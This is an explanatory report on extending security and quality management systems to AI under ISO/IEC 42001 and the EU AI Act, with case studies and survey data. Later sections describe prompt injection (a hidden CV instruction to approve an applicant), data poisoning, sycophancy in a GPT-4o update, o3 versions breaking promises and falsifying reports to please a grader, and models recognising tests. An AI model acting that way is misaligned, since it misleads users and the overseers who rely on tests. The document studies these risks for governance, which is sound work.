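Only two risks appear on both lists, so the estimate of 50 is very uncertain. The method also assumes that the two lists are independent. If the outside team takes its headings from the same standard as the company, both will tend to find and overlook the same risks, and the estimate will be too low. Auditors would need a team that works differently from the company, as the Jeep's penetration testers did. They would also have to visit companies with extended systems and companies with new ones, whether or not those companies had ever had an accident.

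## How organisations are adding AI to the systems they already have

Fines and accident reports usually concern management systems that organisations extended years earlier. Many organisations are extending theirs to AI now, so observers can see what they reuse and what they add before much has gone wrong. The main standard for this is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 as the first international standard for AI management systems.

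### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

The requirements follow ISO's common structure, so a company certified in information security will recognise the clauses on leadership, planning, audits and management review. The new material is mostly in the annexes. As Dhiman explains, one annex contains 38 controls for AI, grouped under nine objectives. Another lists sources of risk, such as a lack of explainability, or "model drift", in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions change. A model can drift without being attacked, so a team that looked only for attackers would have little reason to consider drift without the list.

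The largest addition is an assessment of how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to assess risks to its information but has no equivalent of this assessment. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan. In a security assessment, its staff would ask whether someone could steal the applications or tamper with the model. In an impact assessment, they would also have to ask what happens to people the model wrongly turns down, even if the software works as the bank intended. Of all the new requirements, this one seems the most likely to help staff notice harms that are not security problems.

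ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, but contracts, circumstances or the law determine which risks are unacceptable. An auditor can therefore confirm that a bank assessed the effects on loan applicants without deciding whether its loans are fair. A certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit every year.

### How a logistics company mapped the standard

TVS Supply Chain Solutions UK, a logistics company, has an AI assistant called Sidekick. When an employee types a question, the software finds relevant passages in the company's documents and program code, and a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) writes an answer. *TVS Sidekick* (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company began to build an AI management system around the assistant.

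TVS already had management systems for information security, quality, health and safety, business continuity and the environment. It first mapped the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 to these systems and marked the subjects to focus on.

| Subject in ISO/IEC 42001 | Marked as a focus for new work |
|---|---|
| Purpose and requirements | No |
| Objectives and change | No |
| Leadership and policy | No |
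| Roles and responsibilities | No |
| Awareness and training | No |
| AI risks | Yes |
| Monitoring and measuring | Yes |
| Continuous improvement | Yes |

This is roughly what one would expect from ISO's shared structure. The unmarked row on training is doubtful, though, because employees who have learned to spot suspicious e-mails may not have learned to check a chatbot's answers.

Under "AI risks", TVS listed clauses 6.1.1 to 6.1.3 and 8.1 to 8.4, but not 6.1.4, which requires an organisation to define how it will assess effects on individuals and society. ISO/IEC 27001 has clauses 6.1.1 to 6.1.3 but no 6.1.4, so someone who matched the two standards by number could easily overlook it. The omission may only be a slip in a summary table, because TVS did include 8.4, the clause on carrying out the assessment. Reyero Lobo and colleagues do not describe such an assessment of Sidekick, but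 they say that the details of each part of the system are outside the scope of their paper.

TVS already had a method for assessing risks from its information security work, which rates likelihood and impact. Keeping up with new risks was harder, so the AI team started a library of research on subjects such as fairness, truthfulness and attacks on models. All employees can search it, including through Sidekick. The library gives people prompts from outside the company's own records, which should help if Russo and Kolzow are right, although somebody still has to turn a research finding into an entry in the risk register.

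The monitoring is further from what an AI risk analyst would need. TVS counts messages and users, and measures response times and the average number of messages per session. These figures show whether employees use Sidekick, but not whether its answers are correct. An employee who has to ask again after a wrong answer would add to the message count and make the assistant look more popular. Reyero Lobo and colleagues present the figures as a starting point for measures of performance and safety, and suggest adding a way for employees to report incidents.

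In March and April 2025, TVS also interviewed 24 members of its IT department and asked if they had any concerns about using AI at work. Eight did. They had no major objection to Sidekick as long as it had the right information and access levels, conditions that a security manager might also set. But some interviewees also worried about their jobs or distrusted AI tools, and a security register has no obvious heading for either concern. TVS could not have learned of these concerns from its usage figures, but it did by asking an open question. Warehouse staff might have raised other concerns, but TVS interviewed only people in IT.

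### Whether "minimal effort" is enough

Pötsch (2024), in *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, argues that a company with an information security management system can add an AI management system "with minimal effort", because the standards for the two systems share a structure and the company can build on the way it already handles risk. Some existing security controls will cover AI as they stand, others will need additions, and a few new ones will be needed.

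Pötsch tested how well existing security controls fit AI, using IT-Grundschutz, a detailed security framework from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Each of its modules sets requirements for one subject. Pötsch identified common uses of AI, described the equipment, software, models and data behind them, and checked which modules applied.

Several existing modules did, including those on data protection, backups, cloud services and outsourcing. Pötsch proposed four new ones for what remained:

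| Proposed module | What it covers | What Pötsch leaves to the AI management system |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Secure introduction and use of AI, compliance, monitoring | Aspects of transparency outside the security chief's job |
| Data | Privacy, protection against loss and manipulation, records of where data came from | Quality, timeliness, relevance and ethical standards |
| Model | Security, manipulation, environmental impact | Transparency and traceability |
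| Platform | Secure set-up and operation of AI services | – |

The last column contains most of what makes AI different from other software, and Pötsch did not map it in the same detail. The paper therefore supports only the claim that a company can extend its security system to cover AI security. It doesn't establish that the rest of an AI management system takes little effort, and it reports no hours, costs or experience from a company that tried.

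The method also made it hard to find gaps outside security. Pötsch compared the German framework with one from the EU's cybersecurity agency, so both lists came from security specialists. An analyst who starts with equipment and data will find the server that holds job applications, but may not ask whether the model treats the applicants fairly. Pötsch acknowledges that the ISO standards leave the boundary between the two management systems unclear, and proposes a German standard to define it.

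### Who is in charge of AI

If people look for risks under the headings they know, the risks a company notices will depend partly on whether it gives AI to its privacy, security or legal staff. The privacy professionals' association IAPP and the software company Credo AI surveyed more than 670 people in spring 2024 for the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025). About half of AI governance staff worked in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. When asked which departments would become more involved, 57 per cent named privacy, 55 per cent legal and compliance, 53 per cent security and 52 per cent IT.

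More recent figures disagree. AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* cites IAPP research in which 67 per cent said that the main responsibility rested with the privacy function. But when the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search asked 514 chief information security officers which executive was accountable, privacy did not come first at companies of any size. Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, reports these answers:

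| Annual revenue | Most common owner of AI governance | Share naming the security chief |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | Security chief (26%) | 26% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | Chief information officer (38%) | 11% |
| $10 billion or more | Chief AI officer or head of AI (22%) | 7% |

Between 15 and 19 per cent, depending on company size, said no single executive was accountable.

The surveys' results probably differ because the IAPP's research draws on the privacy profession, while IANS surveyed security chiefs. The questions also differed, which matters because a chief information officer can be accountable to the board while privacy staff do most of the work.

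None of the published results compare the risks that the different owners record, and the nearest evidence is about their methods. According to the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, organisations that build on a privacy programme commonly add questions about AI to their existing privacy assessments. The first question in such an assessment is often whether the project uses personal data. A model that schedules repairs for lorries might use none, so the employee filling in the form could stop before reaching the questions about AI.

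Companies can avoid this by widening what triggers a review. Mastercard's AI programme grew out of its privacy and data strategy teams, but it screens AI projects across the company. It concentrates on those that use personal information or might affect people, society or Mastercard's reputation. At Boston Consulting Group, specialists in engineering, security, data protection and law assess the same project at different stages, and the company treats AI that may involve children as high-risk even where the law does not. At TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company, any employee can join the group that tests AI systems for weaknesses. The companies supplied these accounts themselves, so they show what a broader search can look like but not how many risks it finds.

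A study could test whether the team that owns AI risk affects which risks are recorded by comparing the risk registers of companies that have bought the same AI product, such as a tool for ranking job applicants. If privacy teams mostly recorded leaks of applicants' data and legal teams mostly recorded lawsuits, that would suggest the choice of owner matters. The companies would need to have similar revenue because, in the IANS figures, ownership varies with revenue.

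### Treating AI models as insiders

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive proposed that companies treat the most advanced models as insider risks, a category security management already uses for employees with access to important systems (Nadella, 2026, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*). The models need not be malicious, because any capable insider can make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control.

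For decades, companies have managed insiders by checking who they are, limiting what they can reach, recording what they do and keeping sensitive systems apart. Nadella wants the controls on a model to sit outside the model, and traces this to a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to bypass the mechanism that enforces its permissions. He also wants companies to test whole systems continuously, avoid depending on one model, and keep records that nobody can alter. In his view, audits should not rely on the model under review, an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, and companies should tell those affected when something goes wrong.

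The comparison corrects a weakness in security registers, which tend to focus on outsiders. An AI agent that deletes the wrong files has a valid account and permission to use it, much like the dispatcher who looked up drivers' movements. Nadella repeated the idea in Sydney in November. In *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, Neely (2026) adds that banks already separate what an analyst is able to do from what the analyst may approve, while most companies that introduce AI settle both "with a single click".

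But insider controls mainly limit access, and some harm comes from work the company has asked for. Suppose the retailer gives its marketing analysts' job to a model. The model has its own account, can open only the purchase records, leaves a complete log and has an emergency brake. It still calculates which customers are pregnant. Nadella wants auditors to be able to check whether a system's behaviour matches the original intent, but that check would miss the harm here because the retailer intended the model to do this.

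Models also differ from employees in ways that affect the usual safeguards. A company can check a new employee's references and threaten dismissal, but it can't do either with a model. Thousands of copies of one model can also make the same mistake at the same time, which employees seldom do. Using several different models should reduce this risk, though models trained on similar data may share some faults.

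Nadella presents his proposal as an approach to containment and governance, "setting aside the hard problem of alignment", which means making a model pursue the goals people intend. Microsoft also has separate categories for loss of control and harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). A security team that adopted only the insider comparison would have reason to restrict a model's access, but might never ask whether the model manipulates the people it talks to.

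### How the EU AI Act lets companies combine systems

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies that supply high-risk AI to have a risk management system and a quality management system. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and safety functions in some regulated products. Many of these companies already need similar systems under other EU laws, and the Act allows them to combine those systems with the ones it requires.

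A manufacturer of software that reads X-rays must already manage risks and quality under medical device law. The AI Act lets it add the new requirements for risk (Article 9) and quality (Article 17) to its existing procedures. Banks can meet most of the Act's quality requirements by following the governance rules in EU financial law.

Under the Act, a company that combines the procedures must still look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. The X-ray company's engineers have long experience of looking for injuries but perhaps very little experience of looking for discrimination. If they only add a "fundamental rights" column to an injury register, they will be taking the same shortcut as the hospital team that added a privacy column.

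*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022), which analyses the 2021 draft, describes Article 9 as a backup to the Act's specific requirements on subjects such as data, human oversight and cybersecurity. The drafters assumed that some risks would remain even if a company met all these requirements, so the company must find those risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. Like the FAA's special conditions for aircraft, Article 9 makes someone look beyond the existing rules, but here the company itself usually decides what those rules have left out.

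### Why ISO standards were not enough for the Act

The EU normally uses "harmonised" European standards to turn general legal requirements into detailed ones. Once the European Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. ISO/IEC 42001 does not have this status.

According to Pötsch, the European Commission's researchers concluded that the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and two related standards do not directly address the specific requirements of the EU AI Act. The researchers regarded ISO/IEC 27001 as a foundation for the Act's cybersecurity rules, but found that existing standards paid too little attention to security risks specific to AI.

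One difference is what "risk" means. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that ISO's general risk management standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which may be good or bad. ISO and IEC's guide for safety standards defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A model could serve a bank's objective of reducing bad loans very well while wrongly rejecting thousands of people. The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 considers the effects on those people, but the Act goes further by prohibiting some uses of AI and requiring companies to reduce certain risks.

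Another difference is that an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines an organisation, while the Act regulates individual AI systems. Dhiman therefore warns against treating certification as a substitute for legal compliance. The retailer's privacy certificate was likewise no substitute for complying with the GDPR.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards specifically for the Act. Their draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025. Some related international standards were also late. When Reyero Lobo and colleagues listed relevant standards in August 2025, ISO and IEC had not yet published several of them, including those on transparency and on keeping logs.

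Most of the rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the standards were not ready. Under a May 2026 agreement, systems for uses such as hiring and credit scoring must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The delay gives companies time to do impact assessments properly. It also means that a company preparing now will probably start from ISO/IEC 42001 and its existing systems, and may then do a second gap analysis against the European standards when they are ready.

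### Searching beyond a named list

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models, which could pose large-scale, or "systemic", risks.

The code lists four risks that every company following this chapter must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must also search separately for other risks. It first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using information about its own model and similar ones (including incidents and near misses), outside research, and information from the EU's AI Office. It then analyses the nature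 and sources of those risks, decides which are systemic, and develops scenarios for them.

The code is better than a form with a box labelled "other" because it requires companies to follow a procedure to look for risks beyond the four it names. But a company can search half-heartedly and conclude that it found nothing, and an outsider would struggle to tell this from a thorough search. Microsoft's framework has headings for the same four subjects and one more, advanced autonomy. The similarity doesn't prove that the search was narrow, since several companies may have looked widely and agreed on the same priorities. To judge how widely a company searched, the AI Office would have to see the longer list of risks that the company considered and rejected.

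Ziosi and colleagues reviewed research and published frameworks to identify unsolved problems in managing the risks of advanced general-purpose models. They point out that ISO/IEC 42001 and the related guidance on AI risk mainly address systems built for particular tasks. A company that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 without ever having had a security management system can therefore still work from an outdated list of risks.

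Many AI companies' own safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do, such as helping to make a weapon, and on its tendencies, such as undermining safeguards. They examine less systematically what the model can access once someone connects it to other software, and how people will use it. Ziosi and colleagues classify this gap as a failure to apply existing knowledge. Better research alone would not fix it, because companies would also have to change what they assess.

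They consider unprecedented events a harder problem. Analysts in older industries can learn from decades of accidents, while databases of AI incidents depend heavily on voluntary reports and over-represent cases that attracted publicity. Established techniques such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) also require someone to divide a system into parts and say what each should do, which is difficult for a model with thousands of uses. Published lists of AI risks can help people notice risks they would otherwise miss, but the lists may also seem more complete than they are.

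An analyst may identify a risk and a control for it but have little evidence that the control works. Many controls for advanced AI are new, so an analyst doing a gap analysis can record that a company has a safeguard long before anyone knows how often it fails. In that case, "in place, effectiveness unknown" would be a more accurate entry than "met" or "partly met".

Some harms appear only after a company has built another developer's model into its own product or workplace. The developer tests the model before release, when it may not know who will use it or for what, and the standards give limited guidance on how to divide responsibility between the companies. Employees at a company like TVS may be the first to see a problem, but if the company records only how many questions they ask the model, the developer is unlikely to hear about it.

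## Which AI failures the older systems are likely to miss

If people look for risks under the headings they already have, a company that extends its security and quality systems to AI will probably be quick to notice and record AI failures that resemble something already in those systems. The weaker the resemblance, the less attention a failure is likely to get.

An AI failure can resemble a risk the older system already covers in its harm, cause, control or test. The number of these four that match is a rough measure of how similar the two are. To judge whether a company has paid attention to a risk, an auditor could check whether the risk has its own entry in the register and a control designed for it. An entry such as "AI may make mistakes" would be too general to count.

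Henderson and Clark's work suggests a different order. If risks that resemble familiar ones mislead people more than completely new ones do, companies will probably handle the risks in the middle of the list worst, because they think they already have a solution for them.

### From stolen models to models that recognise tests

Model theft closely resembles the file theft that older security systems cover. A trained model is a large file of numbers, and a thief who copies it takes a trade secret. Security staff already know how intruders and dishonest employees steal files, how to restrict access to files and encrypt them, and how to hire testers who attempt the theft.

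Data poisoning, in which someone alters the training data so that the model learns something wrong, is nearly as close a match, because security staff have long protected records against tampering. The match is weaker when a company collects text from the public web, because an outsider can plant poisoned text there before the company's protections apply.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something a model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail. The model may then leak data or take an unauthorised action. These harms are familiar, but the usual control does not work.

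The other five failures can happen without an attacker. A model may flatter users and agree with them instead of answering accurately, which researchers call sycophancy. A lonely user may come to depend on a chatbot over months of emotional conversations, although no single reply would alarm a reviewer. Training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. A model may learn to produce whatever the training process scores highly, even when the developers wanted something else. Finally, a model may notice signs that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use.

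Suppose the retailer that predicted pregnancies adapts an AI model to answer customers' health questions. The table shows what a hurried gap analyst might write, in order from the closest counterpart to the most distant.

| Failure | Nearest old category | Likely entry | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Theft of trade secrets | Met: encryption and access control | Rivals can imitate a model by asking it many questions |
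| Data poisoning | Tampering with records | Met: only approved staff can change the data | Outsiders may have written some of the data |
| Prompt injection | Injection flaws in websites | Met: developers keep commands and data apart | The model receives both as one text |
| Flattery | Customer satisfaction | Met: users rate the answers highly | Users may like the answers because they flatter |
| Long emotional conversations | Harmful content | Met: a filter blocks dangerous replies | Harm can build up from harmless-looking replies |
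| Traits that spread from narrow training | Side effects of software changes | Met: the update passed its tests | The tests cover the task that changed, not unrelated ones |
| Seeking the grader's approval | Quality checks | Met: the model scores well | The score does not reveal why |
| Recognising tests | Acceptance testing | Met: the model passed before release | It may behave differently afterwards |

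All of these entries could be true. The earlier ones are mostly incomplete, but some of the later ones are misleading because the failure itself improves the measured result. Flattery raises users' ratings, and a model that seeks its grader's approval will do well on whatever the grader measures.

The order of the last five is debatable. Quality managers know that a product can please customers and still harm them, so flattery may be closer to familiar risks than it looks. Recognising tests comes last because it undermines the tests that other entries depend on. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a precedent, since their software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a developer may not know that a model has learned to tell a test from ordinary use.

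### Why the fix for injection flaws does not carry over

Many websites keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a site puts a visitor's text directly into a command, an attacker can type a command of their own and copy every customer's record. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

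A large language model receives the developer's instructions and the material it should work on as one run of text, with no separation between them, and predicts what comes next. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's AI system that scores CVs. If an applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application, the model may do so.

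Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to prioritize the developers' instructions. These measures make attacks harder, but they do not create the boundary between instructions and data that a database has. Filters that block known phrases are even less useful, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C reports that many security professionals with experience of websites assume prompt injection is like SQL injection. He suggests it is more like another old category, the "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks a language model can always be confused, so the remedy is to limit what the model can do. For instance, a model that reads e-mails from strangers should have no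 more power than a stranger. If a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do without the model.

The retailer's security system therefore contains a useful counterpart, under access control, but an analyst who matches risks by name will choose the wrong one. This fits Henderson and Clark's account better than one in which attention steadily declines. Security specialists noticed prompt injection early, and OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software weaknesses, puts it first among attacks on applications that use language models. Many of them misjudged the control, though the evidence is one specialist's impression from talking to colleagues.

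### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. Four days later, it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had tested the update before release, but none of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user could cause, although they also included questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

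The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive results and released the update.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's community forum, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT evolves. Thumbs-up ratings show whether users liked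 an answer, but they don't measure how months of agreement may affect those users.

The update is only partly an example of a missed risk. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thinks the biggest mistake was giving more weight to the automated tests and user trials than to the expert testers' concerns. On that view, people sensed the problem and managers set it aside. But the testers could not say exactly what was wrong. Russo and Kolzow's findings on availability suggest that they might have recognised sycophancy if their form had included a heading for it.

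Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (invented facts) as reasons to block a release, even when it couldn't measure them precisely. It had previously used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a release. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

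OpenAI also acknowledged that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Part of the danger therefore came from a change in how people used the product. OpenAI does not describe its release process as an extension of an older management system, so the case is evidence about the effect of categories, but not about the effect of extending a system.

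### When good behaviour depends on the grader

A model that behaves honestly in training may have learned to be honest, or it may have learned that its grader rewards honesty. The two models behave identically as long as the grader rewards honesty, so adding more tests of the same kind will not distinguish them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. If each copy then followed the preferences of the grader in its documents, the model was seeking the grader's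 approval.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
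| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A test in which the model could falsify reports produced the same pattern. Later versions also generally sided more with the grader on questions of coding style, although the increase was small or uncertain in some tests. The tests covered unreleased versions and a limited range of tasks, so the results do not show how often a finished product would behave this way.

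The late version's 9 per cent should worry a gap analyst, because a company that happened to test honesty in a setting where the model had learned to expect a reward for it would get a good result and might reasonably mark honesty "met".

Højmark and colleagues also found signs that training a model on a narrow behaviour can change how it acts on other tasks. They examined a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On an unrelated choice between two ways of writing code, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. In a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. They cite earlier studies in which training on such cheating also increased misbehaviour in other situations.

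Several developers now have evidence that models recognise graders and tests. Some models mention a possible grader unprompted in their written reasoning. When Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training, it found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning had mentioned grading. Højmark and colleagues trained models on documents partly because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

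A simple calculation shows what this does to a test record. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate m in ordinary use, recognises a share r of its tests, and behaves perfectly in those. The tests will then show a failure rate of

m × (1 − r)

If m is 5 per cent and r is 90 per cent, the company measures 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the true rate. Running ten times as many tests would make this estimate more precise but no more accurate. The bicycle shop had a similar problem with its dry workshop floor and could repeat the test in the rain, but the company has to find a test that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use.

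### Which risks official documents cover

Counting governance documents is a rough way to check whether familiar risks get more attention. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including proposals that never became law. An AI model rated how fully each document covered 24 types of risk. The table shows some of the results.

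| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Share of mentions with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks | 332 | 49% | 22% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38% | 27% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 37% | 16% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 26% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 12% | 29% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 26% |
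| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 5% |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 9 | 1% | 11% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | – |

The first column broadly fits the prediction. Theft, poisoning and prompt injection would come under security, which nearly half the documents mention. Emotional dependence would probably come under overreliance, and seeking a grader's approval would probably come under AI pursuing its own goals. Hung and colleagues suggest that risks get more attention when they fit an established regulatory category.

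They add that such risks are also more likely to receive operational detail, but their figures do not consistently support this. Of the documents that mention AI pursuing its own goals, 26 per cent give detailed measures for it, compared with 22 per cent of those that mention security. The figures for risks from several interacting AI systems fit the claim better, since only one of the nine documents that mention these risks gives detailed measures.

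Two other rows fit the pattern badly. Competitive dynamics, such as companies cutting corners in a race, has no obvious counterpart in a security system, yet it appears in more than a third of the documents. Environmental harm has a very close counterpart in environmental law but appears in only 38 documents. The collection mostly leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, so authors may have omitted the environment because other rules already cover it.

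Governance failure scored 267, which would be another exception, but the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map* warns that the AI model misapplied this category and that the high count is unreliable. The Repository found a similar overall ranking across about 1,000 documents, but this is weak confirmation because most of them also come from the US federal government.

These writers were drafting policy rather than extending a management system, and they may have concentrated on security because attacks are common and costly. The counts therefore show that attention is uneven but don't establish why.

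The risks covered by companies' own safety frameworks are harder to count. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) combined published frameworks from leading AI companies with other public material to describe a typical developer that uses AI agents to write its own code. The published material was fairly detailed about access controls, monitoring, code review and sandboxes, which confine a program to a restricted area. It gave much less detail on who writes the policies behind those controls and who has the authority to pause or restrict a model. The detailed parts have close counterparts in ordinary IT security, as the prediction would suggest. But companies may have assigned the other duties internally without publishing who holds them, and the paper did not count which risks each framework lists.

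Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their AI systems. Misuse resembles the threats that security teams already deal with, so a risk is sometimes missing because nobody looked for it, rather than because old categories diverted attention.

### FMEA and STPA applied to AI systems

Hazard analysis might catch risks that a gap analysis misses. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports the first impressions that 30 practitioners at six companies had of FMEA, which starts from failures of parts, and STPA, which starts from unacceptable losses. The practitioners welcomed the structure of both methods but found it hard to divide a model into functions. In large models, one said, "the boundaries are not there anymore". They also thought FMEA gave no systematic way to consider how people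 interact with a system, and doubted that either method would work for a model with no defined use.

In a later trial, reported in *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) used both methods at three stages on a product that generates images from text.

| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
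| Combining models into a product | 14 | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals mean little because the two methods count different things and the lists were not exhaustive. Both analyses included the risk that a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words used by particular social groups, a problem the researchers had not seen in earlier work. Only the STPA analysis included problems between teams, such as one team sending its filtering requirements to another too late. Such a delay involves no faulty component, so the analyst had no reason to consider it when working through FMEA's list of data-processing steps.

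The methods may be somewhat worse at finding social harms than the trial suggests. The researchers did not alter either method to look for such harms, but they had gathered information in workshops where they showed artists a list of them. The same person led both analyses, so ideas could pass from one to the other. The researchers also left out the model's internal design because they found it hard to divide into parts or draw as a control structure. A tendency to seek a grader's approval develops inside the model during training, so both analyses could easily have missed it.

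*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three systems: one that warns of sepsis in premature babies, one that doses insulin automatically, and one that generates images for storyboards. It lists 14 possible losses. Two involve death or injury, seven involve performance, money or reputation, and five involve social harms such as loss of privacy or creativity. One hazard is that a doctor misunderstands the reason for an alarm and orders the wrong test.

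They also found a type of scenario that STPA does not usually include, in which retraining, an update or wider use changes a system's behavior faster than its safeguards change. This describes the GPT-4o update fairly well. Carlucci and colleagues independently identified a similar hazard when they applied STPA to their typical developer, in which safeguards no longer match what the model can do. They had decided against using FMEA because they considered it less suited to dangers that arise from how components interact.

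A train door that stays shut during a fire causes harm even though every part works, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) argues that AI can cause harm in the same way. STPA is therefore a promising way to look for harms such as flattery, as long as the analyst lists them among the losses. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately drew their boundary around the developer and left harm to society to a higher-level analysis. An analyst who used that boundary for a chatbot could examine every internal control without considering how the chatbot affects a lonely customer.

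These studies show that people can use established methods to find AI hazards, including some that arise without any component failing. What they find depends heavily on what they count as part of the system. None of the studies compared people who were given an old risk register with people who started without one.

### Who noticed these failures first

AI companies themselves found several of the failures that least resemble the risks older systems cover. OpenAI helped carry out the study of reward-seeking in its own model, and Anthropic published its findings on grader awareness. This counts against the claim that organisations cannot see risks that have no counterpart in their older systems.

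However, the people who noticed were often researchers outside the release process. OpenAI had not made its work on emotional reliance part of that process when it released the GPT-4o update. Similarly, the Jeep manufacturer's penetration testers found the flaw long before the people responsible for recalls acted on it. If this is common, the main problem is that research findings don't reach the release checklist, and giving people a blank page would not fix that. Researchers who already understood how training works were also better placed to suspect that a model was pursuing its grader's approval, as Cohen and Levinthal would expect.

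Other failures were new to everyone. Developers had no name for prompt injection until 2022, and a model cannot detect that it is being tested until it is fairly capable. A team writing a risk register from scratch in 2020 would probably have missed both, so it would be unfair to criticise an older register for omitting them.

Some companies may also notice a risk distant from those their older systems cover, and accept it. A chatbot that agrees with its users may bring them back more often, which gives its owner a reason to tolerate some flattery. Regulators can also give a distant risk its own category. Loss of control has few counterparts in a security system, but companies that follow the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must now consider it.

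### Results that would refute the prediction

People who rank AI failures after they have become famous can be influenced by knowing the outcome. In a fair test, a panel would rate how much each failure differs from the risks the older systems were built to manage, without knowing which companies recorded it. Researchers would then compare the dated risk registers of companies that extended an existing system with those of similar companies that used the same kind of AI but built a new system.

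| Finding | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Companies record distant failures as often and as early as close ones | The prediction is wrong |
| Attention falls with distance, but equally in both groups | The failures are hard to notice, and the old system is not to blame |
| Companies with extended systems record fewer distant failures than the others | The prediction is right, and the old system probably contributes |
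| Companies do worst with partial counterparts such as prompt injection | Henderson and Clark's order is right |
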